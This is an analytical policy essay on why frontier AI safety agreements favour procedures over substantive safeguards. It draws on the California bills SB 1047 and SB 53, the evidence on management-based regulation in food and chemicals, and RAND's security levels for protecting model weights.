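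Downs also thinks ambiguity is not always accidental. Negotiators may leave a phrase vague because they could not agree on anything clearer, and a party can later use the vagueness as an excuse. He suggests that parties who overlooked a problem should be eager to fix the wording once it comes to light, and should manage it fairly easily, while parties who could sign only because the wording was vague will struggle. If the signatories of the White House Accord quickly adopt a strict definition of an "independent" auditor when they next discuss standards, the gap in their text was probably an oversight.

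Simmons noted in a 1998 review that researchers had done little to find out how widespread the selection problem is. That caution still applies to anyone who treats the popularity of an AI floor as evidence that it is weak. The seven existing instruments would look much the same if developers had agreed on them for some other reason.

### How much of the penalty a floor removes

An example shows why the floor's depth matters to a careful developer. Suppose the developer spends eight weeks adding safeguards to a model before release, while an equally advanced rival does only what the floor requires. For simplicity, assume each week of delay does the same damage.

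| Floor in the invented example | Weeks the rival spends | Weeks the careful developer falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0 | 8 |
| Process only | 1 | 7 |
| Safeguards that take six weeks to build | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards that take eight weeks to build | 8 | 0 |

The process floor reduces the careful developer's penalty by one week and the six-week floor reduces it by six, because the rival now has to spend those weeks too. A floor can relieve the careful developer in this way only by burdening the rival.

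The process floor does even worse when judged by depth, meaning how much it changes what developers already do. If the rival already spent a week on testing and paperwork before anyone proposed the floor, the careful developer was seven weeks behind before the floor and is still seven weeks behind after it. Both developers comply fully with the floor, but it doesn't change the penalty for being careful.

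The example leaves out how customers or insurers might react to the test results that a process floor makes the rival publish. Their reaction could make the rival spend more than a week. The example also treats a safeguard level as a waiting period. A real standard requires a certain amount of protection, and a rival with better engineers might provide it in three weeks. The careful developer would then fall five weeks behind instead of two, but the public would still get the protection. The rival would also have a reason to find faster ways of building safeguards, which it would not have if a rule made everyone wait six weeks.

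### Why the least willing developer sets the terms

A 1980 study of fisheries negotiations by the political scientist Arild Underdal suggests why careful developers cannot simply negotiate a higher floor, even if it would help them a great deal. When a joint measure needs the consent of every significant party, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, by Hovi and Sprinz, sets out the assumptions behind this result: all the parties must consent, each judges a proposal only by its own expected gains and losses, and each goes its own way if the talks fail.

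Suppose four developers would accept delays of at most one, three, six and ten weeks. Any floor that takes longer than a week loses at least the first developer, so all four would accept only a floor of one week or less, even though their average limit is five weeks. If a set of procedures takes about a week and any serious safeguard takes longer, they will agree on the procedures.

The result depends on whether the numbers measure the delay each developer would accept alone or the delay it would accept if its rivals were bound too. A developer that would delay by only one week while its rivals carry on might accept five weeks if they had to wait as well. Anthropic's conditional offer to pause is an example. Underdal's rule concerns joint measures, so the relevant number is the delay each developer would accept with its rivals bound.

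Suppose that under a binding floor the four limits rise from one, three, six and ten weeks to five, six, eight and ten. All four developers could then agree on five weeks. The careful developer in the earlier example, which spends eight weeks, would fall three weeks behind instead of seven.

But if the first developer stays at one week, the floor stays there too, however much the others raise their limits, so its reasons matter. If it refuses a longer delay because it fears losing customers to the other three, a common rule removes much of that fear, but the rule won't persuade a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary. A developer may also say that it would wait if others did, but doubt that they would. It would then raise its limit only if someone could check that the others were waiting.

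Hovi and Sprinz describe several situations in which the least willing party does not get its way, including when the others can proceed without it. Underdal later limited the veto to parties whose participation is indispensable. Three of the four developers could sign a three-week floor without the first, but they would be two weeks behind it if it kept to one week. Whether they can proceed without it depends on how many customers it could take from them in those two weeks.

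The other parties can also pay a reluctant party or isolate it. When European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, Britain was the least willing. Other governments isolated it by compensating its former allies, and it eventually gave way. Developers could try something similar by sharing safeguard tools with a less willing rival, which would reduce the time it needed to meet a given standard.

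Voting rules can also help. If three of the four developers could bind the fourth, they would settle on three weeks. A legislature does not need any developer's consent. But a formal right to outvote a party often goes unused. In the environmental arrangements that Hovi and Sprinz tabulate, unanimity or consensus makes up 47 per cent of the decision rules on paper and 79 per cent in practice.

Even a unanimity rule can produce a demanding floor if the parties vote in the right order. Suppose two developers both prefer any floor to none, but one wants six weeks and the other three. If they vote on three weeks first, the more careful developer can veto it, knowing that the other will then accept six weeks rather than nothing. If they vote on six weeks first, the less careful developer can use the same tactic to get three. The tactic works only if both want some agreement, and it would not persuade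 a developer whose limit was one week.

Requiring unanimity also makes an existing floor hard to remove, provided the floor stays in force until everyone agrees to change it. The most careful party can then veto any attempt to weaken it. A voluntary pledge that a company can leave at any time gives much less protection.

### Other reasons why developers agree on process

Developers might settle on procedures even if they were willing to bear a high cost. At least four other explanations are possible, with different implications for what developers would accept.

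The simplest alternative explanation is that nobody knows how strong the safeguards should be. Evaluations are immature, and a level that seems sensible today might prove useless or wasteful next year, so developers agree to test and report in order to find out. If this is right, we would expect them to accept expensive procedures, such as long trials by outside experts, and to fix a safeguard level wherever the evidence is good enough, whereas developers held back by cost would resist both.

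Procedures may also be easier to verify. An outsider can see whether a company has published a document, but may be unable to tell whether a filter would stop a determined expert. If this explanation is right, developers should accept costly rules as long as anyone can check them. Such rules can work, as an example from shipping shows. Downs and colleagues recount that for over two decades, oil tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water, which reduced cargo space and were expensive to install, but were easy for an inspector to see. Compliance became almost perfect. Easy inspection doesn't fully explain this, because ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day.

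A third possibility is that developers differ too much for one level of safeguards to suit them all. For example, one developer may sell access to a model that runs on its own computers, while another lets anyone download the weights. A filter that works for the first may be easy for users to remove from the second's model. Both developers can still publish a framework and test for dangerous abilities. If these differences are the main obstacle, developers with similar products should be able to agree on substantive safeguards, and a floor with different levels for different kinds of release should attract support. The cost of safeguards would still be an obstacle among identical developers, because each would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept to it.

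The remaining explanation is competition law. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to withhold a product is close to a textbook example because it reduces what customers can buy. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the Court refused to accept the dangers of competition as a defence.

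Lawyers for two AI companies would therefore worry much more about a joint promise not to release a certain kind of model than about a meeting to compare testing methods. Sharing methods also carries risk, particularly if the companies discuss prices or launch dates, but it can leave each company free to decide what to sell. A company willing to accept a strict joint halt could still sign only a procedural text on its lawyers' advice.

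If competition law were the main obstacle to substantive floors, laws should set safeguard levels and conditions for halting, while voluntary agreements should consist mostly of procedures. The cost explanation predicts no such difference, because developers that dislike an expensive promise will also lobby against an expensive law.

### What legislators removed from the California bills

Two California bills to regulate frontier AI, both introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, allow a rough test of these explanations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025.

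An early draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, would have required developers to determine whether they could make a "positive safety determination" about a model. By April 2024, before the bill reached the governor, the text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) only authorised them to do this. The bill text does not record who asked for the change.

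Other amendments made the bill stricter. In its analysis, *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed deleting an exemption from some of the bill's duties and adding outside audits from 2028. In the version both chambers passed, the audits were due to start in 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes an earlier version that would have created a state division to issue safety standards and run confidential forums where developers could share their methods for managing risk.

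The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) combined procedural and substantive duties. It required developers to write a safety protocol, follow it, hire an auditor every year and be able to shut their models down promptly. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers could not use such a model themselves either, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

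This ban shows that legislators could write a substantive rule without knowing the right safeguard level, by setting a general standard and leaving courts to apply it. Scientific uncertainty explains why SB 1047 did not specify how many weapons requests a filter must stop, but it does not by itself explain why the later law contained no ban.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting. He also wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence. Neither reason had much to do with delay. His call for evidence fits the view that nobody yet knew enough to set the rules, but a governor mainly worried about the cost to Californian companies might have said the same, so his message cannot settle the question.

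After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on its report. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the new bill took "a very light-touch approach" and set no particular standard for what developers disclosed. It also dropped the vetoed bill's ban on releasing a dangerous model. This fits the selection argument, since a legislator who has just lost a demanding bill has good reason to write a less demanding one.

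Opponents still wanted less. The committee lists thirteen ways in which legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns" after it first passed the committee. Among them, they

- removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million
- took risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, leaving confidential summaries for the state
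- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm
- excluded contractors from the protection for whistleblowers.

All six of these changes weakened procedural duties, their coverage or their enforcement. That counts against the idea that opponents objected only to substantive safeguards, on the grounds that they were premature or hard to verify. One can decide whether a contractor may report wrongdoing, or whether the penalty for a broken promise should be $10 million or $1 million, without knowing how strong a biological filter should be. Audits make a developer's conduct easier to verify, yet they were removed too. A defender of the scientific explanation could reply that auditors had no settled standards to work from. That is a fair point about audits, but it does not explain the lower penalty.

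The cuts fit the cost explanation better, but they also show that it needs correcting. If all procedures were nearly free, nobody would have fought the ones that were cut. Audits cost money, disclosure can reveal secrets, and a large penalty makes every promise riskier. The duties left in SB 53 are cheap partly because legislators had removed more expensive ones. Step 2 of the argument is therefore true of the procedures in the final law, but not of procedures in general.

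Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million spared smaller companies from the full duties, which makes sense if the same paperwork is a greater burden for them.

The committee attributes the changes to SB 53 to the opposition as a whole, not to individual groups, so the record cannot show that any particular frontier developer asked for the audits to be removed. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it. The record does suggest that committee members had not insisted on a weaker bill, because they had approved the earlier version 10–0.

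Competition law explains little of this. Both bills were proposed statutes, so developers would not have faced the antitrust risk of a private agreement, yet the ban disappeared. Competition law may well have shaped the White House Accord, which competitors signed voluntarily, but it cannot be the general reason why American floors are procedural.

New York's RAISE Act also lost a substantive safeguard. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators then agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul on amendments that brought the Act close to SB 53, and the final text has no such ban. A wish to reduce costs could explain this, but so could a wish to give developers the same rules in both states. New York is therefore weaker evidence for the cost explanation than California,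 where opponents won cuts to procedures that had no counterpart elsewhere, so a wish for matching rules does not explain those cuts.

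## The case for agreeing on process first, tested on other industries

A duty that is easy to meet can still change what a company does if the company does not yet know where its risks are, and supporters of process floors base their case on this. They can accept that rivals agree to easy terms more readily than hard ones, and still think it better for every developer to start looking for risks now than to wait years for agreement on how strong a safeguard must be. Governments have applied rules of this kind to meat plants, fish processors and chemical plants since the 1990s, and researchers have measured some of the results.

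*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out the theory. A government that wants a factory to release fewer toxic fumes can intervene at three points. Technology-based regulation tells the factory which equipment to install. Performance-based regulation limits how much the factory releases and leaves the method open. Management-based regulation requires the factory to find out where the fumes come from, write a plan for reducing them, train its staff and keep records, but lets it choose the remedies and usually the targets too. Most duties in the existing AI floors are management-based, whereas a limit on fumes resembles a substantive safeguard.

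This approach is attractive because the people who run a plant usually know more about it than any inspector. They can find cheaper and better remedies than a government would, they have room to experiment, and they may follow their own rules more willingly than rules from outside. A safety researcher at an AI developer has a similar advantage over an official who has never seen the model in training.

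### When planning rules suit a problem

Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning rules mainly for problems where neither limiting outcomes nor requiring a particular technology would work well. Limiting outcomes works only if the government can measure them, or something closely correlated with them, at a reasonable cost. Requiring a technology works only if companies are very similar and their methods stay stable. When neither condition is met, a planning rule may be the best remaining choice, provided the government knows broadly what it wants and can make companies plan properly.

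Meat is their clearest example. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but a plant must sometimes ship its meat before the results arrive. Plants also differ too much for one technology to suit them all. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. The plant lists what could contaminate its food at every stage and picks the points where it can control the danger. It then sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records whether it keeps to that limit.

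Frontier AI only partly meets the first condition. Nobody can measure a model's contribution to a biological attack that has not happened, but a developer can measure how often its filter stops experts who try to get help with weapons. A regulator could set a minimum for that rate, provided the test is a good guide to how the filter performs in real use. The case for planning rules is therefore stronger for loss of control, where it is hard even to define a passing result, than for filters or the security of model weights, both of which hired attackers can test.

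Frontier developers also meet the condition about variety only in part. One American rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities, from drug makers to public wastewater plants. Frontier developers are few and build broadly similar products, so a common technical rule would suit them better than it would suit those facilities. But their methods change quickly, and Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as a kind of variety. A law that prescribed a particular filter might be out of date by the next generation of models.

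The small number of AI developers also weakens the case for letting them plan unsupervised. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve American fish processors' plans in advance, apparently because it lacks the money, while Canada's better-funded regulator does approve plans in advance. A government with ten AI developers to supervise could afford to read every plan before a release.

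Whether it could judge them is less certain, and the food industry's early record gives reason for doubt. The FDA visited fish processors only once a year. On about half of those visits, the product line the inspector had chosen was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. After three years, most processors still had plans that broke the rule. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at its meat plants all the time, but they could only check whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete.

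An AI developer could fail in the same way. If its framework doesn't cover the risk that a model might copy itself to another company's computers, the developer can follow the framework perfectly and still have no safeguard against that.

### Why a company would act on what it finds

Coglianese and Lazer model a company that decides first whether to study its risks, at a cost *C*, and then whether to act on what it finds. The study tells the company *M*, its own net gain or loss from acting. Before the study, it knows only the expected value, E(*M*). Without regulation, it pays for the study only if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and then acts only if *M* is greater than zero.

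In their example, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that a study will uncover a way to save $1 million. E(*M*) is therefore $100,000. The firm will not pay, say, $150,000 for the study, even if the saving exists.

A duty to plan is enough for this firm, because once it has found the saving it will act out of self-interest. Some AI risks are probably like this. A developer might not spend a month checking whether its model reveals one customer's data to another. If a floor required the check and the developer found a leak, it would have good reason to fix it.

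The biological weapons case is different. Suppose the study shows that a model gives novices real help, and that a good filter will take eight weeks to build. The danger falls mostly on strangers and the delay falls on the developer, so *M* is negative. Under a duty to plan, the developer would then document the problem without building the filter. To change that choice, the government needs a penalty for inaction, and the expected penalty has to exceed what the filter costs, even after allowing for the chance that the developer escapes notice. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common situation is that the company lacks sufficient reason either to study or to act.

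The same model also shows the risk of adopting substantive rules without procedures. Suppose the government punishes firms that fail to act on a danger but does not oblige them to look for one. The firm in the example might also see a 10 per cent chance that its study will reveal a problem it must spend $2 million to fix. The expected value of the study would then fall from $100,000 to minus $100,000, giving the firm a reason not to run it. A halt condition that depends on a developer's own test results would give the developer the same reason to avoid testing, unless the floor also required the tests. This is a good argument for including procedures in a floor, but it does not show that a floor should contain only procedures.

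### Four ways a process duty could change conduct

In the one way that the model describes, managers learn of risks they would otherwise have missed. Massachusetts relied on this in its Toxics Use Reduction Act, which requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study their use and plan how to reduce it. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm need not carry it out. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects. That figure would include a plant that did only the cheapest project.

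Disclosure can also reveal a company's carelessness to people with power over it. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, reports on a Harvard conference where several participants saw information as the main reason these strategies work. Managers learn about liabilities they could reduce, and outsiders can learn whom to pressure. If an AI developer published a bad test result, engineers might leave, a bank might buy a rival's model, or a court might later treat the result as proof that the developer had known of the danger.

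But a common code can also make careless companies harder to spot. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this a "smoke screen". Without a code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and those differences would show outsiders which ones were serious. Once every company has adopted the same code, outsiders can no longer tell them apart this way. For AI, this risk depends largely on whether a floor requires developers to publish results that outsiders can compare, or only lets them all claim membership.

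A third mechanism works through the written policy. When a meat plant sets a limit in its HACCP plan, an inspector can check the plant's records against it. California's SB 53 similarly lets the state hold a developer to its own framework. But a policy can also protect the firm that wrote it. King and Lenox point out that after an accident, a firm can cite its membership of a scheme as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework might make the same defence.

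Finally, procedures can produce the evidence needed to set a safeguard level. If every developer ran the same trial on its filters, regulators would learn what a good filter can achieve and could require other developers to match it. The Department of Agriculture set standards for levels of *E. coli* and *Salmonella* alongside the duty to plan, which it could do because laboratories can count bacteria. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study for regulators of pipelines, offshore drilling and other industries, raises doubts about setting such standards for disasters. Records of near misses can help a regulator judge whether its rules are working, but near misses may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to support an enforceable limit.

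### Pollution planning laws

The best evidence for planning rules comes from the fourteen American states, including Massachusetts, that adopted them for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared those that had to plan with those that did not. Plants under planning laws cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more, and they were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a production process to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash describe earlier results in which plants under these laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants not covered by them.

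Because these were laws, clean plants could not skew the results by volunteering, which makes this evidence more convincing than most studies of voluntary schemes. But states choose their own laws, and those that passed planning rules may also have pressured polluters in other ways. Massachusetts claims that its Act was at least partly responsible for an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states without a comparable programme did better than the national average in those years.

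The plants also report these figures themselves, in annual filings to a public federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution prevention plans, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changes in reporting.

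Even people who think these laws worked make only modest claims for them. Coglianese and Nash doubt that such strategies produce gains large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental policy. Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, call the gains from flexible rules in general "marginal and at times only potential".

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a voluntary version. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the American trade association created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy, a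 view many people now hold of AI developers.

Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no performance levels. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but not by any set amount, and King and Lenox observe that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and antitrust law limited how far it could punish members.

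King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated what each facility would release given its size and type of business, and scored it by how far its actual releases were above or below that estimate.

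Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than other firms, although this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. Their models explain little of the variation in improvement, and members may have looked dirtier at the start only because they reported more carefully. The evidence that the programme brought no benefit is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

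The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the decade. After 1990 non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. If so, it improved outsiders' conduct more than its members'. Lenox told his university's student newspaper that the general improvement came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

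Such comparisons are weakened by the fact that firms chose whether to join. If firms joined because they expected trouble with pollution, members would do badly even under a useful programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more or less likely to join but should not otherwise affect its plants' pollution. Their data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. The results were no more favourable to Responsible Care. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study and King and Lenox's among those suggesting that voluntary programmes can be counterproductive, but they also cite researchers who found other such programmes quite effective.

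*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to accidents at 2,963 plants and found, by contrast, that membership improved safety. The same codes helped with explosions and not with fumes, perhaps because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while fumes mostly harm the neighbours. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* put the American chemical industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. In the two-stage model, *M* is more often positive for accidents than for fumes.

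If that is the reason, process floors should work best on AI failures that hurt the developer. A company has a strong incentive to stop its own agents from deleting its code or leaking its secrets, so a duty to look for such faults may be enough. It has less incentive to prevent harm to strangers when nobody could trace the harm to its model.

Responsible Care originally had no outside check, but from 2005 the industry required every participant to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The pollution studies described here end before that change, so their findings apply only to the earlier version of the programme.

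### ISO 14001 and demands from customers

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. A facility that adopts it sets its own goals, assesses its progress and corrects problems. The standard does not guarantee any particular level of performance, and a facility does not have to publish anything that would let outsiders judge how well it is doing.

Certification can still have force if customers insist on it. Ford required its suppliers to obtain it, so a supplier that refused risked losing the business. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey led by Richard Andrews of the University of North Carolina that covered 3,200 manufacturing facilities in four sectors. Some facilities had adopted a formal environmental management system because a customer demanded one. Their managers reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than managers at facilities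 that had no such system and faced no such demand. The survey found no significant difference on other aspects of environmental performance.

Those are managers' own accounts, and a manager who has just spent a year installing a system may be inclined to think well of it. The pattern is still believable, because using less energy and spilling less material saves money, and a company would be glad to make these improvements once somebody had made it look for them.

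### What separated the programmes that worked

The table compares these schemes with two that had government backing: the meat rules and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators inspect one another.

| Programme | Outside check | Penalty for breach | Outcome anyone could measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution planning laws | In Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner certified each plan | A legal duty to plan; in Massachusetts, no duty to carry out the plan | Yes, reported releases each year | Larger cuts in releases |
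| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required for its environmental codes in the 1990s | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Yes, reported releases each year | No benefit for pollution; fewer safety problems |
| Management systems that customers demanded | Certification, if the customer required it | Possible loss of the customer | Partly; the survey used managers' own reports | Better on energy, recycling and spills only |
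| HACCP in meat plants | Government inspectors | Government enforcement | Yes, bacteria in samples | *Salmonella* down by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product |
| INPO | Industry inspectors, with a government regulator behind them | The regulator could shut a plant | Hardly, because serious accidents are rare | Highly successful, in the judgement of the scholar Joseph Rees |

Having a measurable outcome cannot by itself explain why the state laws did better than Responsible Care, because plants under both reported to the same public register. The more obvious difference is that the laws bound companies that would rather have stayed out, while Responsible Care was voluntary. Complying with a law also earns a company no special reputation. Responsible Care offered its members a better reputation without first checking whether they deserved it, and relatively dirty firms had the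 most to gain from that.

INPO shows that an industry body can be strict if an outside authority backs it. King and Lenox recount that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO also had fewer members than the chemical association, and regulation had reduced competition between them, so a careful operator had less to fear from a careless one. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed what effective schemes share: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and a forum for changing the rules.

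The Massachusetts law fits this list less neatly, because nobody could punish a firm for ignoring its plan. Factories still cut their chemical use, probably because they had many cheap ways to do so and had never looked for them. Several participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe thought that the largest environmental gains need heavy investment or a change of business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would lead to either. An AI process floor may similarly get developers to make the easy fixes but not to build the eight-week filter.

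None of this isolates the effect of any one feature, since the programmes differed in many ways at once. A programme can also easily get credit for things its members had already done. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary scheme that the Environmental Protection Agency launched in 1998, and they could show real progress since 1992, but much of it came before the scheme existed.

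The European Code comes closest to meeting all these criteria. The White House Accord has the outside auditor that Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s, but it has no penalty. Under SB 53 there is a penalty, but no outside examiner certifies that a developer's plan is adequate.

### Harms too rare to count

No AI floor has an equivalent of the yearly pollution figures. Factories release chemicals every day, so researchers can compare 31,000 of them over a decade. Nobody can count AI catastrophes in this way. Even in the chemical industry, King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because accidents happen too rarely to reveal much about a single firm. The National Academies conclude that management rules should make catastrophes less likely, but that the reduction may be impossible to prove.

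Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence that a safety floor had worked, because they would be likely with or without it. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5 per cent a year without a floor, and a good floor halved it, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would be about 60 per cent without the floor and 78 per cent with it. There would also be no obvious comparison group, since a successful floor would cover every frontier developer at once.

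Figures for losses can mislead for the same reason. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40 per cent fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997 as a sign that the accident rules helped. But the rule to protect workers came in 1992 and the rule to protect the public came in 1996, so half of that period had passed before either existed.

Partial success also helps less in preventing a catastrophe. A factory that eliminates nine-tenths of its toxic fumes greatly helps its neighbours, but if a developer closes nine of the ten ways around its biological filter, a determined attacker may need only the one that remains.

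The best substitute for counting disasters is probably counting near misses, as the National Academies suggest. For AI, these might include a model that got past one safeguard before another stopped it, or a user who extracted part of a dangerous recipe. The counts would need to be interpreted carefully, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more near misses than one that barely looks, and would therefore appear more dangerous in a published table.

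## The case for fixed safeguard levels and shared capability thresholds

A safety floor has to be judged by things people can measure before a catastrophe, such as how hard a model is to steal or how often it completes a simulated cyberattack. Supporters of substantive floors want a common minimum on measures like these, because otherwise each developer decides for itself how much protection is enough.

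Anterola, Ball and colleagues argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that the lack of a shared measure can weaken safeguards. A company with a lax or vague threshold can claim that its commitments resemble those of its rivals, who then come under pressure to match its threshold. If every company used the same threshold and the same test, outsiders could check the claim.

A rule of this kind needs a capability threshold, which determines the models it covers, and a safeguard level, which determines how well developers must protect them. If developers agreed only on the threshold, they might all have to act once their models could break into a corporate network, but one could respond by vetting each customer and another by adding a filter that users can easily get around.

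### Security levels for model weights

The most developed safeguard levels are for preventing the theft of model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. It usually assigns a protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method that the measure blocks.

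| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires | Effort and loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training | Small; modern cloud services provide much of it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews | Good industry practice, applied everywhere |
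| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security | Less direct access for researchers, constant testing by hired attackers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers | Much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers | Rethought data centres, years of work; not possible in 2024 |

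The step from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 does not cover insiders. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reports that Google DeepMind was then planning only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. An employee who wanted to sell the weights might have got past those defences. The EU Code's minimum, which covers insiders and non-state outside attackers, is roughly SL3.

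At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. If the weights took up 2,000 gigabytes and the hardware let out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

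Strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Even if a company guards its main servers perfectly, an attacker can steal the model from a second copy on a less secure machine. A floor based on RAND's levels would therefore have to cover the whole organisation. RAND did not write its lists of measures as a compliance standard, so a regulator would first have to turn them into one.

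*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts to do this for the highest level. The draft, written for an industry task force, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. It puts the weights on a network with no outside connections, in enclaves that each occupy a single facility. Large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

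Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. Competition discourages any one company from spending so much, and a company would bear only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state compromised its models. Nevo therefore proposes that the American government first help develop the tools and pilot facilities, then decide whether to require their use.

Even perfect protection for model weights would not protect the research ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that these ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them.

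### Company thresholds that sound alike

Companies agree more about the wording of misuse thresholds than about how to measure them. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the biological thresholds of six companies. In slightly different words, all six companies base their thresholds on whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon. Developers still have to judge for themselves how much help is "significant".

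Developers also use different baselines to measure how much help a model adds. In May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and Amazon used whatever else was publicly available at the time. If a new model is only slightly more useful to a novice than one already on the market, it could count as adding little help under Amazon's baseline but a great deal under OpenAI's.

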